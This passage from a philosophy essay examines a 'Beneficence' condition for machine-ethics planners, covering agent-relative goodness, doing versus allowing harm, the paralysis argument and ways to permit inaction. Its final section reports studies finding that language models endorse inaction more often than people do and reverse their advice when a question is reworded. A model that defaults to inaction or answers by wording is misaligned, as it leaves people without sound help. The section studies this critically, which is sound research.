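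| Franz's option | Goodness | Constraint | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder one person | −1 | forbidden | not excluded |
| Do nothing | −2 | not excluded | forbidden |

A rule that includes both conditions permits neither option. Limarga and colleagues suggest that when no plan is acceptable, the agent may face an ethical dilemma, but people who believe in the constraint don't think Franz faces one. They think he should do nothing, even though the result will be terrible. The combined rule therefore misrepresents their view, which the constraint alone represents correctly.

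### Giving each agent a different scale

The main reply to all these conflicts is to change the measure of goodness. Amartya Sen asked why Othello, as Desdemona's husband and killer, should assign her death the same moral value as an uninvolved observer does. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have since used agent-relative goodness to recast common-sense morality as a view about producing good outcomes. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes Dreier's recipe for doing this, which is to count whatever features of an act are relevant under a moral theory among the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, for example, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence.

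To capture constraints, the scores have to differ between agents. If murders by Franz were simply worse than other people's, Hans ought to commit a murder to stop Franz from committing one. But Hans is under the same constraint as Franz. Each agent i therefore gets a separate measure, gᵢ, and Beneficence becomes:

If π ∈ EPᵢ(Π), then gᵢ(π) > gᵢ(∅).

Suppose each person's own murders count three times as much as anyone else's.

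| Scale | Franz murders one person | Franz does nothing | Is the murder an improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −1 | −2 | yes |
| Franz's | −3 | −2 | no |
| Hans's | −1 | −4 | yes |

Franz acts on his own scale, so Beneficence now forbids the murder without help from a separate constraint. But it still forbids doing nothing, because −2 isn't greater than −2. No other weight would help, since nothing can score higher than itself on any measure. Agent-relative goodness therefore gives the right verdict on the murder but still leaves Franz with no permitted option. (Whether to relax the strict comparison depends on the moral standing of inaction.)

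The weight of 3 also limits the constraint. Franz may commit one murder to stop four, since −3 is better than −4. This suits people who think constraints can be overridden when enough is at stake. For the constraint to be absolute, a murder one commits must outweigh any number of murders by others. Dreier's recipe achieves this by giving not committing murder oneself strict priority over everything else.

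Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, describes a case that requires a further adjustment to the measure. You have started a runaway trolley that will kill five people, and you now regret it. You can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. If you push him, you will have committed one murder instead of five, so if each murder you commit has a weight of 3, you score −3 instead of −15. To forbid the push, the measure must give extra weight to the murder you would commit now, so it must depend on the time as well as the agent.

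Special duties fit the method more easily than options do. If the father's scale gives his daughter's welfare triple weight, taking the appointment changes the score by 3 × 5 − 6 = +9. If the trumpeter's scale gives her own interests double weight, her practice scores 2 × 3 − 4 = +2, so she may play. But if she could give up a benefit of 3 so that her neighbours gain 4, doing so would score −6 + 4 = −2 on her scale. Beneficence would then forbid the generous act because of the same weighting that permits her to favour herself.

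Scheffler's prerogative avoids this because it always permits the best outcome. A designer could imitate it by permitting any plan that counts as an improvement on either the neutral scale or the agent's own. We can combine the two tests by giving each plan a score equal to the larger of its two gains over doing nothing. Practising and the generous plan then pass, with scores of 2 and 1. But this score no longer measures how good the world is, from the agent's position or anyone else's.

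A planner that uses such a measure also needs a description of the world that records who did what. If the final state lists only the dead, the planner can't distinguish a murder by Franz from one by Hans. If the planner is a machine, someone also has to decide whether to give extra weight to the machine's own acts, its owner's or both.

### What "good relative to" means

Schroeder argues that defenders of this method haven't explained what the agent's scale measures. The scale can't measure what is good *for* the agent, because special duties often require people to sacrifice their own interests. If it measures what seems best from the agent's point of view, the explanation of the constraint depends on Franz being wrong about which outcome is better, since two murders are worse than one.

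We could instead treat "good relative to Franz" as a theoretical term, like "electron", whose meaning comes from the theory it appears in. But then, Schroeder says, we could just as well call the property "orange relative to Franz". Few people would be attracted to a theory on which they should bring about whatever is most orange relative to them, even if all its verdicts were the same. If the theory seems more attractive with "good" in place of "orange", we must already have some understanding of agent-relative goodness, and Schroeder doubts that we do.

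An agent-relative version of Beneficence faces a serious problem, because we have no independent way to set its weights. Much of the appeal of requiring improvement comes from the fact that we can judge some worlds better than others, such as a world with less pain, before we know what anyone ought to do. We can't find out in a similar way whether a murder Franz commits should count three times as much as one committed by someone else, or thirty times. If we choose the weight by asking what he ought to do, we can't then use the weighted measure to decide what he ought to do.

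Portmore claims that agent-relative goodness preserves the attractive consequentialist idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best available outcome. Schroeder argues against this claim in *Not So Promising After All* (2006), and the 2007 article develops the point with an analogy. An atheist who uses "God" as a name for a wristwatch can say "God exists" without becoming a believer. Similarly, someone who reinterprets "best" as "best relative to the agent" can repeat the consequentialist's sentence without accepting the consequentialist's idea.

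Responding to an early version of these arguments, Portmore offered an account of what the two kinds of goodness have in common. One outcome is better than another if it is fitting for everyone to prefer it, and better relative to Franz if it is fitting for Franz to prefer it. Schroeder replies that the two definitions conflict in the case they need to explain. If one murder is better than two, it is fitting for everyone to prefer one murder. Since "everyone" includes Franz, it is better relative to him that he commit it.

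A defender might answer the objection by defining neutral goodness in terms of the preferences fitting for an uninvolved bystander. That would fit Portmore's habit of contrasting the agent's position with a bystander's, but "better" would no longer imply "better from every position". Schroeder doesn't regard the objection as conclusive. He claims only that defenders of agent-relative theories haven't shown that their theories have the attractions of ordinary consequentialism, not that the theories are false.

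### Verdicts that no ranking can reproduce

If a suitable measure of goodness could reproduce every moral theory, it would be trivial to say that we should maximise the good. Brown proves that this is not so. In his model, each choice is between a finite number of possible worlds, and a theory is consequentialist if its permitted options are always the best on exactly one complete ranking of worlds. This holds if and only if the theory satisfies three conditions:

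- *Agent Neutrality*: everyone who faces the same menu gets the same verdicts.
- *No Moral Dilemmas*: every menu contains a permitted option.
- *Dominance*: if a theory permits x and forbids y in one menu, it forbids y in every menu that contains x.

Constraints like Franz's violate Agent Neutrality. Suppose that in one world you violate someone's rights and I don't, and in another the reverse is true. If each of us could choose between these worlds, you should choose the one in which I am the violator, and I should choose the other.

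Brown considers repairing the definition with a single ranking of pairs, each made up of a world and an agent, but concludes that each agent still has a different thing to maximise, rather than everyone maximising a single thing, "the good". Such a ranking seems natural, since two runners can share the goal of winning the race even though different outcomes would count as success for each, but it contains comparisons that affect no verdict. For example, we could add 100 to every score on Hans's scale without changing what Hans or Franz should do. Many rankings therefore fit the same verdicts.

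Beneficence is compatible with this result, because it compares two outcomes relative to the same agent. But we can no longer say that a plan leaves the world better without saying relative to whom. The murder by Franz makes the world better relative to Hans and worse relative to Franz, and we cannot tell from the verdicts how to combine their scales.

The improvement rule isn't consequentialist in Brown's sense, even with a neutral measure. It satisfies Agent Neutrality and Dominance, but it permits nothing when no option is an improvement. The same is true of the rule that leaves Franz without a permitted option. Brown finds moral dilemmas implausible and thinks consequentialism is better for ruling them out.

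Some permissions that depend on who is acting violate Dominance. Brown's example is a theory by Ted Sider that lets people neglect their own welfare for the sake of others. The theory permits any outcome with the highest total welfare, counting either everyone or everyone except the agent.

| Outcome | Agent's welfare | Other person's welfare | Verdict with all three available | Verdict without X |
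|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | permitted | |
| Y | 0 | 1 | permitted | permitted |
| Z | 1 | 0 | forbidden | permitted |

When all three outcomes are available, Y must rank above Z, because the theory permits Y and forbids Z. When X is unavailable, Y and Z must tie, because the theory permits both. No fixed ranking can satisfy both requirements. Measuring goodness relative to the available outcomes would make this possible, but Brown objects that too many rankings would again fit the theory's verdicts.

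### Acts and what they bring about

Muñoz argues that the method undermines its own motivation even before it makes goodness relative. In the standard footbridge case, someone else's trolley is about to kill five people, and pushing the large man will save them, so that one person dies instead of five. Dreier and Portmore can call this result worse only if they include the push in the outcome and count it as bad in itself.

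Muñoz argues that the idea that it can't be wrong to produce the best outcome is compelling only if acting is nothing more than producing outcomes. On that view, two acts with the same effects don't differ in themselves. Muñoz imagines a supervillain who can make people vanish by thinking about it. In one case, five people will vanish unless he makes a sixth vanish, so he makes the sixth vanish. In another, all six are about to vanish, and he saves five. The effects are identical, so anyone who judges the first act worse must accept that an act is more than what it produces.

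There may also be reasons that Muñoz calls *responsive*, because they respond to facts about the situation, such as a person's right or an earlier promise. We already recognise that evidence gives us a reason to believe something, whatever the results of believing it. If a despot offers you a fortune for believing that 2 + 2 = 5, the money is no evidence that it does. A promise might likewise give you a reason to act that doesn't depend on making the world better.

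Hurley also rejects the assumption that every reason for action is a reason to bring something about. Someone who wants Sue to attend a meeting can bring this about by paying her or calling in a favour. But when Sue decides whether to attend, she ordinarily considers the reasons for going, rather than ways to bring about her own attendance. People also sometimes bring something about to keep a promise. If someone plants a tree because he said he would, it seems odd to insist that he is trying to increase the number of promises he has kept.

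A designer could reply that a planner needs correct verdicts but doesn't need to share our reasons for them. Brown's definition of consequentialism is similarly limited, since it requires only that the right acts be the ones with the best outcomes, not that they be right for that reason. Muñoz's and Hurley's arguments don't apply to such a planner, but they do count against anyone who defends Beneficence by saying that only outcomes could matter and then adds the badness of killing to g.

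Duties and permissions that depend on who is acting also challenge the view that accepts Beneficence alongside a separate constraint. The view is consistent, but if another person's right can be a reason not to kill even when killing would improve the world, it is hard to see why a promise couldn't be a reason to help a friend even when helping makes the world slightly worse. A defender of both conditions must explain why responsive reasons can forbid improving the world but can never justify a plan that fails to improve it.

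### Goods other than welfare

The philosopher Michael Smith disputes the assumption that a plausible moral theory must tell us to produce welfare, counted the same way for everyone. He argues from the connection between moral obligations and reasons for action that we must not interfere with any agent's exercise of rational capacities, and that we must do what we can to make sure agents have such capacities to exercise. These obligations require us to produce goods, but the goods are agent-relative and are not welfare, which Smith considers valuable at best as a means.

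With a measure of this kind, different plans would satisfy Beneficence. Teaching a child to reason could pass even if it made nobody happier. A free concert that gave thousands of people pleasure would fail if it had no effect on anyone's capacities.

Defenders of a welfare measure have a strong reply based on the Pareto principle, understood here as the principle that an outcome is better if everyone is better off in it. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001) that every measure that gives weight to something besides welfare conflicts with this principle, under the mild assumption that small gains in welfare change the measure only slightly. Suppose such a measure ranks outcome x above outcome y, although each person has the same welfare in both. If everyone in y is then made very slightly better off,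 the measure still ranks x higher, although everyone is now better off in y.

For example, let g be total welfare minus 5 for each act of interference. Three people each have a welfare of 10, and a plan would interfere with one of them but raise all three to 11. Doing nothing scores 30 and the plan scores 33 − 5 = 28, so Beneficence would forbid the plan even though it benefits everyone, including the person whose choice it overrides.

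A designer can avoid the clash by using other values only to break ties in welfare, so that even the smallest gain in welfare outweighs them, but hardly anyone who cares about rights or promises thinks they matter so little. Consent is often a more attractive solution, because Nozick's constraint concerns people who haven't consented, and someone who stands to gain will often agree. It doesn't help with an unconscious patient, or with someone who would gain from the interference but refuses it. In such cases, a believer in rights has to accept that it can be wrong to make everyone better off.

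Sen proved a related theorem in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), using preferences instead of welfare. In his example, a prude and his lewd neighbour have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have his neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man's preference about his own reading settles what is better, it is better that nobody reads the book than that the prude does, and better that the neighbour reads it than that nobody does. But both men prefer the prude's reading it to the neighbour's, so the Pareto principle implies that this is better. The three judgements form a circle, so no measure of goodness can be consistent with them all. Many liberals would blame the conflict on the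 men's preferences about each other's reading and give up the Pareto principle for preferences of that kind.

That response can't be used when agent-relative scales lead to losses in welfare, a problem Derek Parfit explored in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two fathers can each persuade a school to move some extra teaching from the other's child to his own. The disruption wastes half the benefit, so each father's plan takes 4 units of welfare from the other's child and gives his own child only 2. If each father counts his own child's welfare three times, each plan scores 3 × 2 − 4 = +2 and passes the agent-relative version of Beneficence. But if both fathers go ahead, each child loses 2, and the result scores 3 × (−2) − 2 = −8 on each father's scale. On a neutral measure, each plan scores 2 − 4 = −2, so Beneficence forbids both.

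## When doing nothing is thought to be allowed

A babysitter has got a baby to sleep in a flat with creaking floors. Suppose the evening will score 5 if she sits still, 3 if she tidies up and 1 if she vacuums. She should obviously sit still. But if doing nothing is the baseline, Beneficence forbids sitting still, because g(∅) > g(∅) is false on any measure of goodness. It also forbids tidying and vacuuming, which score lower, so she has no permitted plan.

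The null plan fails this strict test in every situation, whether it is the worst available option or the best. Most people think the difference matters. They would condemn someone who sat still while a child drowned nearby, but not the babysitter.

### Advice that the principle doesn't support

Jamieson and Elliot think that an agent should do nothing if her every action would make the world worse. They use the world without her as their baseline partly to get this answer. Whether the answer follows from their principle depends on whether her presence makes a difference.

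Suppose the baby would be alone without the babysitter, and the evening would then score 0. Sitting still improves on that by 5. Tidying and vacuuming are improvements too, but sitting still does more good with less effort, so the efficiency condition forbids them if it covers alternatives that take less effort. The babysitter should therefore sit still, and no extra rule is needed.

Now suppose the parents are in the next room and the evening would go just as well without her. The baseline is 5, sitting still only equals it, and no plan passes. Jamieson and Elliot have this kind of case in mind when they tell the agent to do nothing if she can't improve on the baseline. But their principle permits an action only if it brings some gain. If doing nothing counts as an action, it is wrong here under that principle, and their advice is an additional rule for cases in which no plan passes.

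They could reply that the principle judges only actions, and that doing nothing isn't one. But that would give moral weight to the distinction between acting and not acting, and they chose their baseline to avoid doing that.

### Doing harm and allowing it

In omission-based ethics, doing nothing usually needs no justification. The central claim is the *doctrine of doing and allowing*, which holds that our reasons against doing harm are stronger than our reasons against allowing equal harm. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, illustrate it with a case from Philippa Foot. You are driving to a beach to save five people from the tide. The only route that will get you there in time is a narrow path, where someone is stuck in your way. Most people think you may not drive over her, although you may leave one person to die while you rescue five others.

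The doctrine doesn't fully explain this verdict, because driving on would also do good by saving the five. MacAskill and Mogensen follow Shelly Kagan in adding a *harm–benefit asymmetry*, the claim that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to provide benefits of the same size.

Perhaps the best argument for treating harm this way is that a duty not to harm can apply to everyone, all the time, without taking over their lives. Nobody can prevent every harm, but a person can usually avoid harming anyone by doing nothing. The medical maxim "first, do no harm" expresses a similar priority. But a doctor could follow it by treating nobody, so medicine also needs a duty to help.

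The duty to help others may be less strict. Cullity's *Beneficence* explains that Kant and Mill both held it to be an *imperfect duty*, which leaves people some discretion over when they help and whom. Cullity thinks this discretion has limits. If I could easily save your life, I have to do it, and a nurse can't choose which of her patients to look after.

The limits are harder to identify when one small donation after another could help someone in desperate need. On the common-sense view, the duty to give ends when the total cost to the donor becomes significant, but Cullity says this judgement needs a defence. Contractualists, who base morality on rules we have reason to agree on, can argue that people have reason to insure one another against disaster, but not on terms that would stop them living independent lives. Kantians can argue that the duty to help protects people's ability to direct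 their own lives, and that an unlimited duty would damage that ability in the helper.

If either defence succeeds, someone who has done her share may sometimes do nothing. Strict Beneficence never allows her to.

### Answering for what we let happen

The opposing view is *negative responsibility*, the idea that we are as responsible for what we allow as for what we do. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who attacked it, thought it follows from consequentialism. If all that matters is which states of affairs the world contains, it can't matter in itself whether I cause a death or let someone else cause it.

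In one of Williams's examples, George is a chemist who badly needs work but opposes chemical and biological weapons. He can have a job researching them, and if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. In another, Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to release nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself.

Williams took utilitarians to hold that George should obviously accept the job and Jim should obviously shoot. He doubted that they were right about George. He accepted that they might be right about Jim but denied that this was obvious, because their answer leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. He connected this idea with integrity, and argued that utilitarians can't make sense of how a person's actions relate to their own projects.

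A utilitarian may call Jim's refusal self-indulgent, since he would let nineteen more people die to spare his feelings. Williams agreed that this charge could make Jim ask how seriously he objects to the killing, but denied that it could force him to see the situation as a utilitarian does.

But negative responsibility doesn't support the strict test. Someone who accepts it condemns inaction when the agent could have done better, and the babysitter couldn't have done better. Neither side of this dispute has a reason to forbid the null plan when it is the best plan available.

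*Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* cites the book that contains Williams's attack as a source for its condition of the same name, which requires that plans that keep the same initial facts true get the same verdict. But that formula expresses a different idea. For example, a rule could permit a plan if and only if everything true at the start is still true at the end. This rule satisfies the condition because its verdicts depend only on which initial facts remain true. If a man is trapped under a car, the rule permits the robot to leave him there and forbids the robot to free him, because freeing him would make it false that he is trapped.

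### A clash with Harmlessness

Limarga and colleagues' Harmlessness condition conflicts with Beneficence over the null plan. Let harms(π) be the set of harms present at the end of plan π. The condition is:

If π ∈ EP(Π), π′ ∈ Π and harms(π′) ⊆ harms(π), then π′ ∈ EP(Π).

Suppose the null plan, doing nothing, is on the menu and EP permits some plan π. If every harm that remains after doing nothing also remains after π, then Harmlessness requires EP to permit doing nothing too, but Beneficence forbids this. So a rule that satisfies both conditions can permit π only if π eliminates at least one harm that doing nothing would leave.

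If doing nothing would leave no harms, such a rule can't permit anything. In a town where everyone is well, a robot may not plant a public garden or put on a concert, however much people would enjoy it.

Eliminating a harm may not be enough either. Suppose one plan repairs a leaking roof, and another repairs the roof and paints over a much-loved mural. If the modeller hasn't listed the loss of a mural as a harm, both plans end with the same harms, and the rule must give them the same verdict. If losing the mural outweighs the repair, Beneficence forbids the second plan, so the rule must forbid the first too.

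The null plan causes a problem only when it is one of the available plans. The 2024 model includes only plans that reach the goal, so it includes doing nothing only if the goal holds from the start. The two conditions are also compatible if g depends only on harms and rises whenever a harm is removed and none is added. A rule can then permit exactly those plans that remove at least one harm and add none. A designer who also wants benefits such as gardens and concerts to count will probably have to give up Harmlessness or the strict comparison.

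### Three ways to permit inaction

The simplest repair is to replace "better than" with "at least as good as":

If π ∈ EP(Π), then g(π) ≥ g(∅).

Doing nothing always passes this *weak test*. The babysitter may sit still, and Franz may refuse to commit one murder to stop two others. In Horton's case of the collapsing building, you may keep your arms and save nobody. If we add the efficiency condition, giving up your arms to save only one child is still wrong, so the verdicts match common judgement about all three options.

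However, the weak test also lets someone watch a child drown. In the fire, it lets the robot stand still while the employees get hurt, if standing still is one of its options. It doesn't fully resolve the clash with Harmlessness either. If a robot in a town without harms can do nothing or paint over the mural, Harmlessness requires the same verdict on both, so a rule that satisfies both conditions must forbid both options.

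Another fix keeps the strict test but adds a fallback for when no plan passes. The agent could do nothing, or it could choose the least bad plan. If doing nothing is both the baseline and an available option, the two fallbacks lead to the same choice unless another plan ties with doing nothing, because a plan that fails the test is no better than doing nothing.

Falling back on inaction and falling back on the least bad plan can give different results if the baseline is the starting state. In the earlier example of a collapsing world, neither the rescue nor doing nothing passes. Inaction leaves the world at 20, and the least bad plan leaves it at 80. The fallbacks also disagree about Franz if a constraint has ruled out the murder but the fallback reconsiders every plan, because the murder is then the least bad plan. A designer should therefore apply constraints first and keep the plans they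 exclude out of the fallback.

A fallback doesn't help in Horton's case, because saving both children passes the strict test. The fallback therefore never applies, and you have to give up your arms. The table shows whether each version lets the agent do nothing. The entries for Franz are for the case where a constraint has already excluded the murder.

| Situation | Common judgement | Strict test | Strict test, falling back on inaction | Weak test |
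|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baby is asleep | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Franz could stop two murders only by committing one | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Saving two children would cost you both arms | yes | no | no | yes |
| You could easily save a drowning child | no | no | no | yes |

The weak test is wrong only about the drowning child, and a designer can correct this by adding a duty of easy rescue. The fallback's mistake about your arms is harder to correct, because further prohibitions can't make a forbidden plan permissible. The weak test therefore seems better for someone who treats Beneficence as one necessary condition among several, although a plan it permits may leave the world no better than doing nothing would. A designer can't correct the improvement rule by adding a duty, because that rule permits every plan that passes its test.

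The third repair is to test something larger than a single plan, such as a whole life or a *policy*, which assigns a plan to each situation the agent may face. We could require a policy to do better overall than always doing nothing.

Suppose a robot will face a hundred situations. In ninety of them, acting can only make things worse, and in each of the other ten the robot can prevent a loss of 5. If it helps in those ten and otherwise stays still, it gains 50 and meets the condition. But it would also meet the condition if it helped in those ten and did 40 units of needless damage.

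A designer could forbid the damage by requiring every plan to pass the weak test and the policy as a whole to pass the strict one. This combination resembles an imperfect duty, because it requires some help but leaves open when to give it. It still lets the robot help once and ignore the other nine people, so it doesn't replace a duty of easy rescue. It is also hard to apply to a whole life, since someone approving a plan today can't know what the agent will do in twenty years.

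### Could everything we do be wrong?

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that if we take long-run effects into account, constraints on doing harm require us to do as little as possible, rather than merely permitting us to do nothing. They consider this absurd, and therefore a reason to doubt standard views about doing harm.

MacAskill and Mogensen start from the kind of effects Greaves describes. A drive to the shop probably changes which children other people conceive, and those children will harm some people and help others. They cite figures on which an American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three accidents in a thousand involve deaths. Roughly one in a hundred of the children who become motorists will therefore be in a fatal crash. The drive will also prevent crashes, because the people who would have been conceived otherwise will never drive.

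They compare the choice to deciding whether to shake a sealed box containing a pair of enchanted dice. You get a dollar if you shake the box. A roll below the average saves a life, and any other roll kills someone. If reasons against killing are stronger than reasons to save lives, it seems wrong to shake the box.

Suppose 500 harms and 500 benefits of equal size will follow whether you drive or stay at home. If you drive, you do the harms, and if you stay, you only allow them. If harms you do count double, the totals are:

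- Driving: 500 − 2 × 500 = −500
- Staying at home: 500 − 500 = 0

Even if the benefits of the groceries were ten times larger, the total for staying at home would still be 500 higher, because both totals would rise by the same amount.

This assumes that benefits count equally whether we provide them or allow them. MacAskill and Mogensen defend the assumption with a case in which you have the only vial of a drug. You can use it to save one person or let someone else use it to save five. You should clearly let the five be saved, which would be hard to explain if saving people yourself counted for much more than letting them be saved.

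Someone who accepted both this argument and strict Beneficence would have no permitted options, because the argument would rule out acting and strict Beneficence would rule out doing nothing.

MacAskill and Mogensen reject several simple replies. One is that we can ignore all improbable harms, but a chance that seems negligible when one life is at stake may not be negligible when a million are. Another is that other people's choices come between the drive and the deaths, but selling weapons to a brutal dictator also does harm through other people's choices. A third is that the causal chain is long and mysterious, but if you press a button on a box of unknown machinery, knowing that a spectator will die as a result, you have killed the spectator.

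The blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) discusses David O'Brien's suggestion that constraints cover only harms we intend or use as a means. Someone driving to a shop neither intends nor uses a crash that the trip happens to cause next century, so this restriction avoids paralysis. But the constraint then no longer forbids you to drive over the person on the path, because their death is only a side effect of reaching the beach.

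A more promising reply is that, as far as anyone can tell beforehand, your drive is as likely to save any particular person as to harm them. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, argues that when behaviour doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, judged in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it.

MacAskill and Mogensen use a case from Frances Kamm against an earlier reply of this kind. A town is considering buying an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Buying it may improve every resident's chances of survival, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to use it. This judgement seems less secure than the one about the person on the path, since every resident would have a reason to vote for the ambulance.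 Someone willing to give up the judgement about the ambulance can accept Unruh's view, which keeps the constraint against running over the person on the path and still permits buying groceries.

An online essay, *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, points out that having a child also causes many unforeseeable harms and benefits. Most people who believe in constraints accept parenthood, so the essay concludes that they can reject the paralysis argument too. But having a child usually adds a person to the world, whereas a drive to the shop mostly replaces one future child with another. Similar benefits would have followed without the drive, so the drive's benefits can't count in its favour in the same way.

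It is also unclear whether keeping still only allows harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until they suffocate, you seem to have killed them. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't sure what makes this case special, and so aren't fully confident that their argument favours immobility. The case also matters for robots, since sending no commands to the motors can harm someone the robot has just fallen on. *Letting Climate Change* discusses related cases of "letting oneself do harm" and treats them as unusual cases of allowing harm, in which the agent's own involvement matters morally.

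MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred solution is to work for the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The expected benefits of such work might be large enough to justify its unforeseeable harms. But this reasoning would justify only actions with that aim, so "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". According to the online essay, the solution fails by its own standard, because anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes the harms in that future more likely.

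### Experiments on omission bias

Psychologists use the term *omission bias* for a tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to equal or smaller harm caused by action. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* describes the standard test, which Ritov and Baron developed. Participants imagine a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine prevents the disease, but its side effects kill between 0 and 10 in 10,000. A parent who refuses the vaccine when it kills 5 in 10,000 doubles the child's risk of death.

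*Nudging Immunity* summarises a study by DiBonaventura and Chapman in which people faced a hypothetical 10 per cent chance of catching a disease. A substantial proportion rejected a vaccine that had at most a 9 per cent chance of causing the same disease. People who showed more omission bias were less likely to get a free flu vaccination in real life.

In the first of three studies in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and 285 people from a representative US sample. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and their omission bias was stronger than the participants'. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that 13 of the dilemmas were moral and that the models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama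 3.1-Instruct.

The second study, with 474 people, also varied the wording of the questions. Most models tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People showed no such bias. The third study, with 491 people, found both biases in the models again, using everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. Dolan reports that people showed neither bias in these dilemmas, which suggests that human omission bias depends on the situation.

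Cheung and colleagues also compared versions of Llama 3.1. The one trained to be a chatbot had both biases, but the one without this training did not. They conclude that the biases probably come from training models to behave as chatbots.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In the first version he waits for your instruction, and in the second he will do it unless you stop him. If a model recommends inaction both times, the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second, and Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias. Within each of three model families, the model with more parameters showed this bias less often.

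| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% (12B) | 29.8% (27B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% (8B) | 11.0% (70B) |
| Qwen3.5 | 27.4% (9B) | 16.5% (27B) |

The other two models were GPT-4o-mini, at 45.0 per cent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 6.3 per cent. Gemini had the opposite problem in 22.7 per cent of the pairs, where it recommended action in both versions. These figures overstate how common omission bias is in moral dilemmas generally, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which simulated defenders of five moral theories disagreed. The average rate was about 30 per cent on the selected scenarios and 12 per cent on a random sample of the rest. None of the eight models is close to the strongest models of late 2026. Asking the models to consider moral principles before they answered reduced omission bias, though bias towards action sometimes increased.

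Experiments like these can't settle whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone may think it wrong to order the deer's death and also think it's not their place to stop a friend. That person can consistently choose inaction in both versions. Calling this a bias assumes that only the deer's fate matters. But reversing one's advice merely because a "yes" has become a "no" is a mistake on any moral view.

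Inaction is harder to defend morally in the vaccination test, because the same child faces both the risk from the vaccine and the risk from the disease. A parent who vaccinates isn't sacrificing one child for others, and the vaccine lowers the child's overall risk. Even people who believe in constraints on harm can therefore think that refusing it is a mistake. Still, *Nudging Immunity* cautions that preferences for inaction aren't necessarily irrational and might survive careful reflection.

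Some experiments also leave it unclear why people choose not to act. *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas* notes that in trolley cases, the option that breaks a moral norm is always an action. A refusal to push someone may therefore express respect for the norm, a general preference for inaction, or both.

Even a clean measurement would not settle the moral question. *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* reports that people feel guiltier about an action than about an omission with the same outcome and intention, but says that psychologists can't decide which morality is better. The guilt could reflect a real moral difference or a habit we should resist. If language models' preference for inaction comes from chatbot training, their agreement adds little support for either view. A designer who uses a language model to check plans should therefore ask it each question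 in both forms and look closely at any plan for which the verdict changes.
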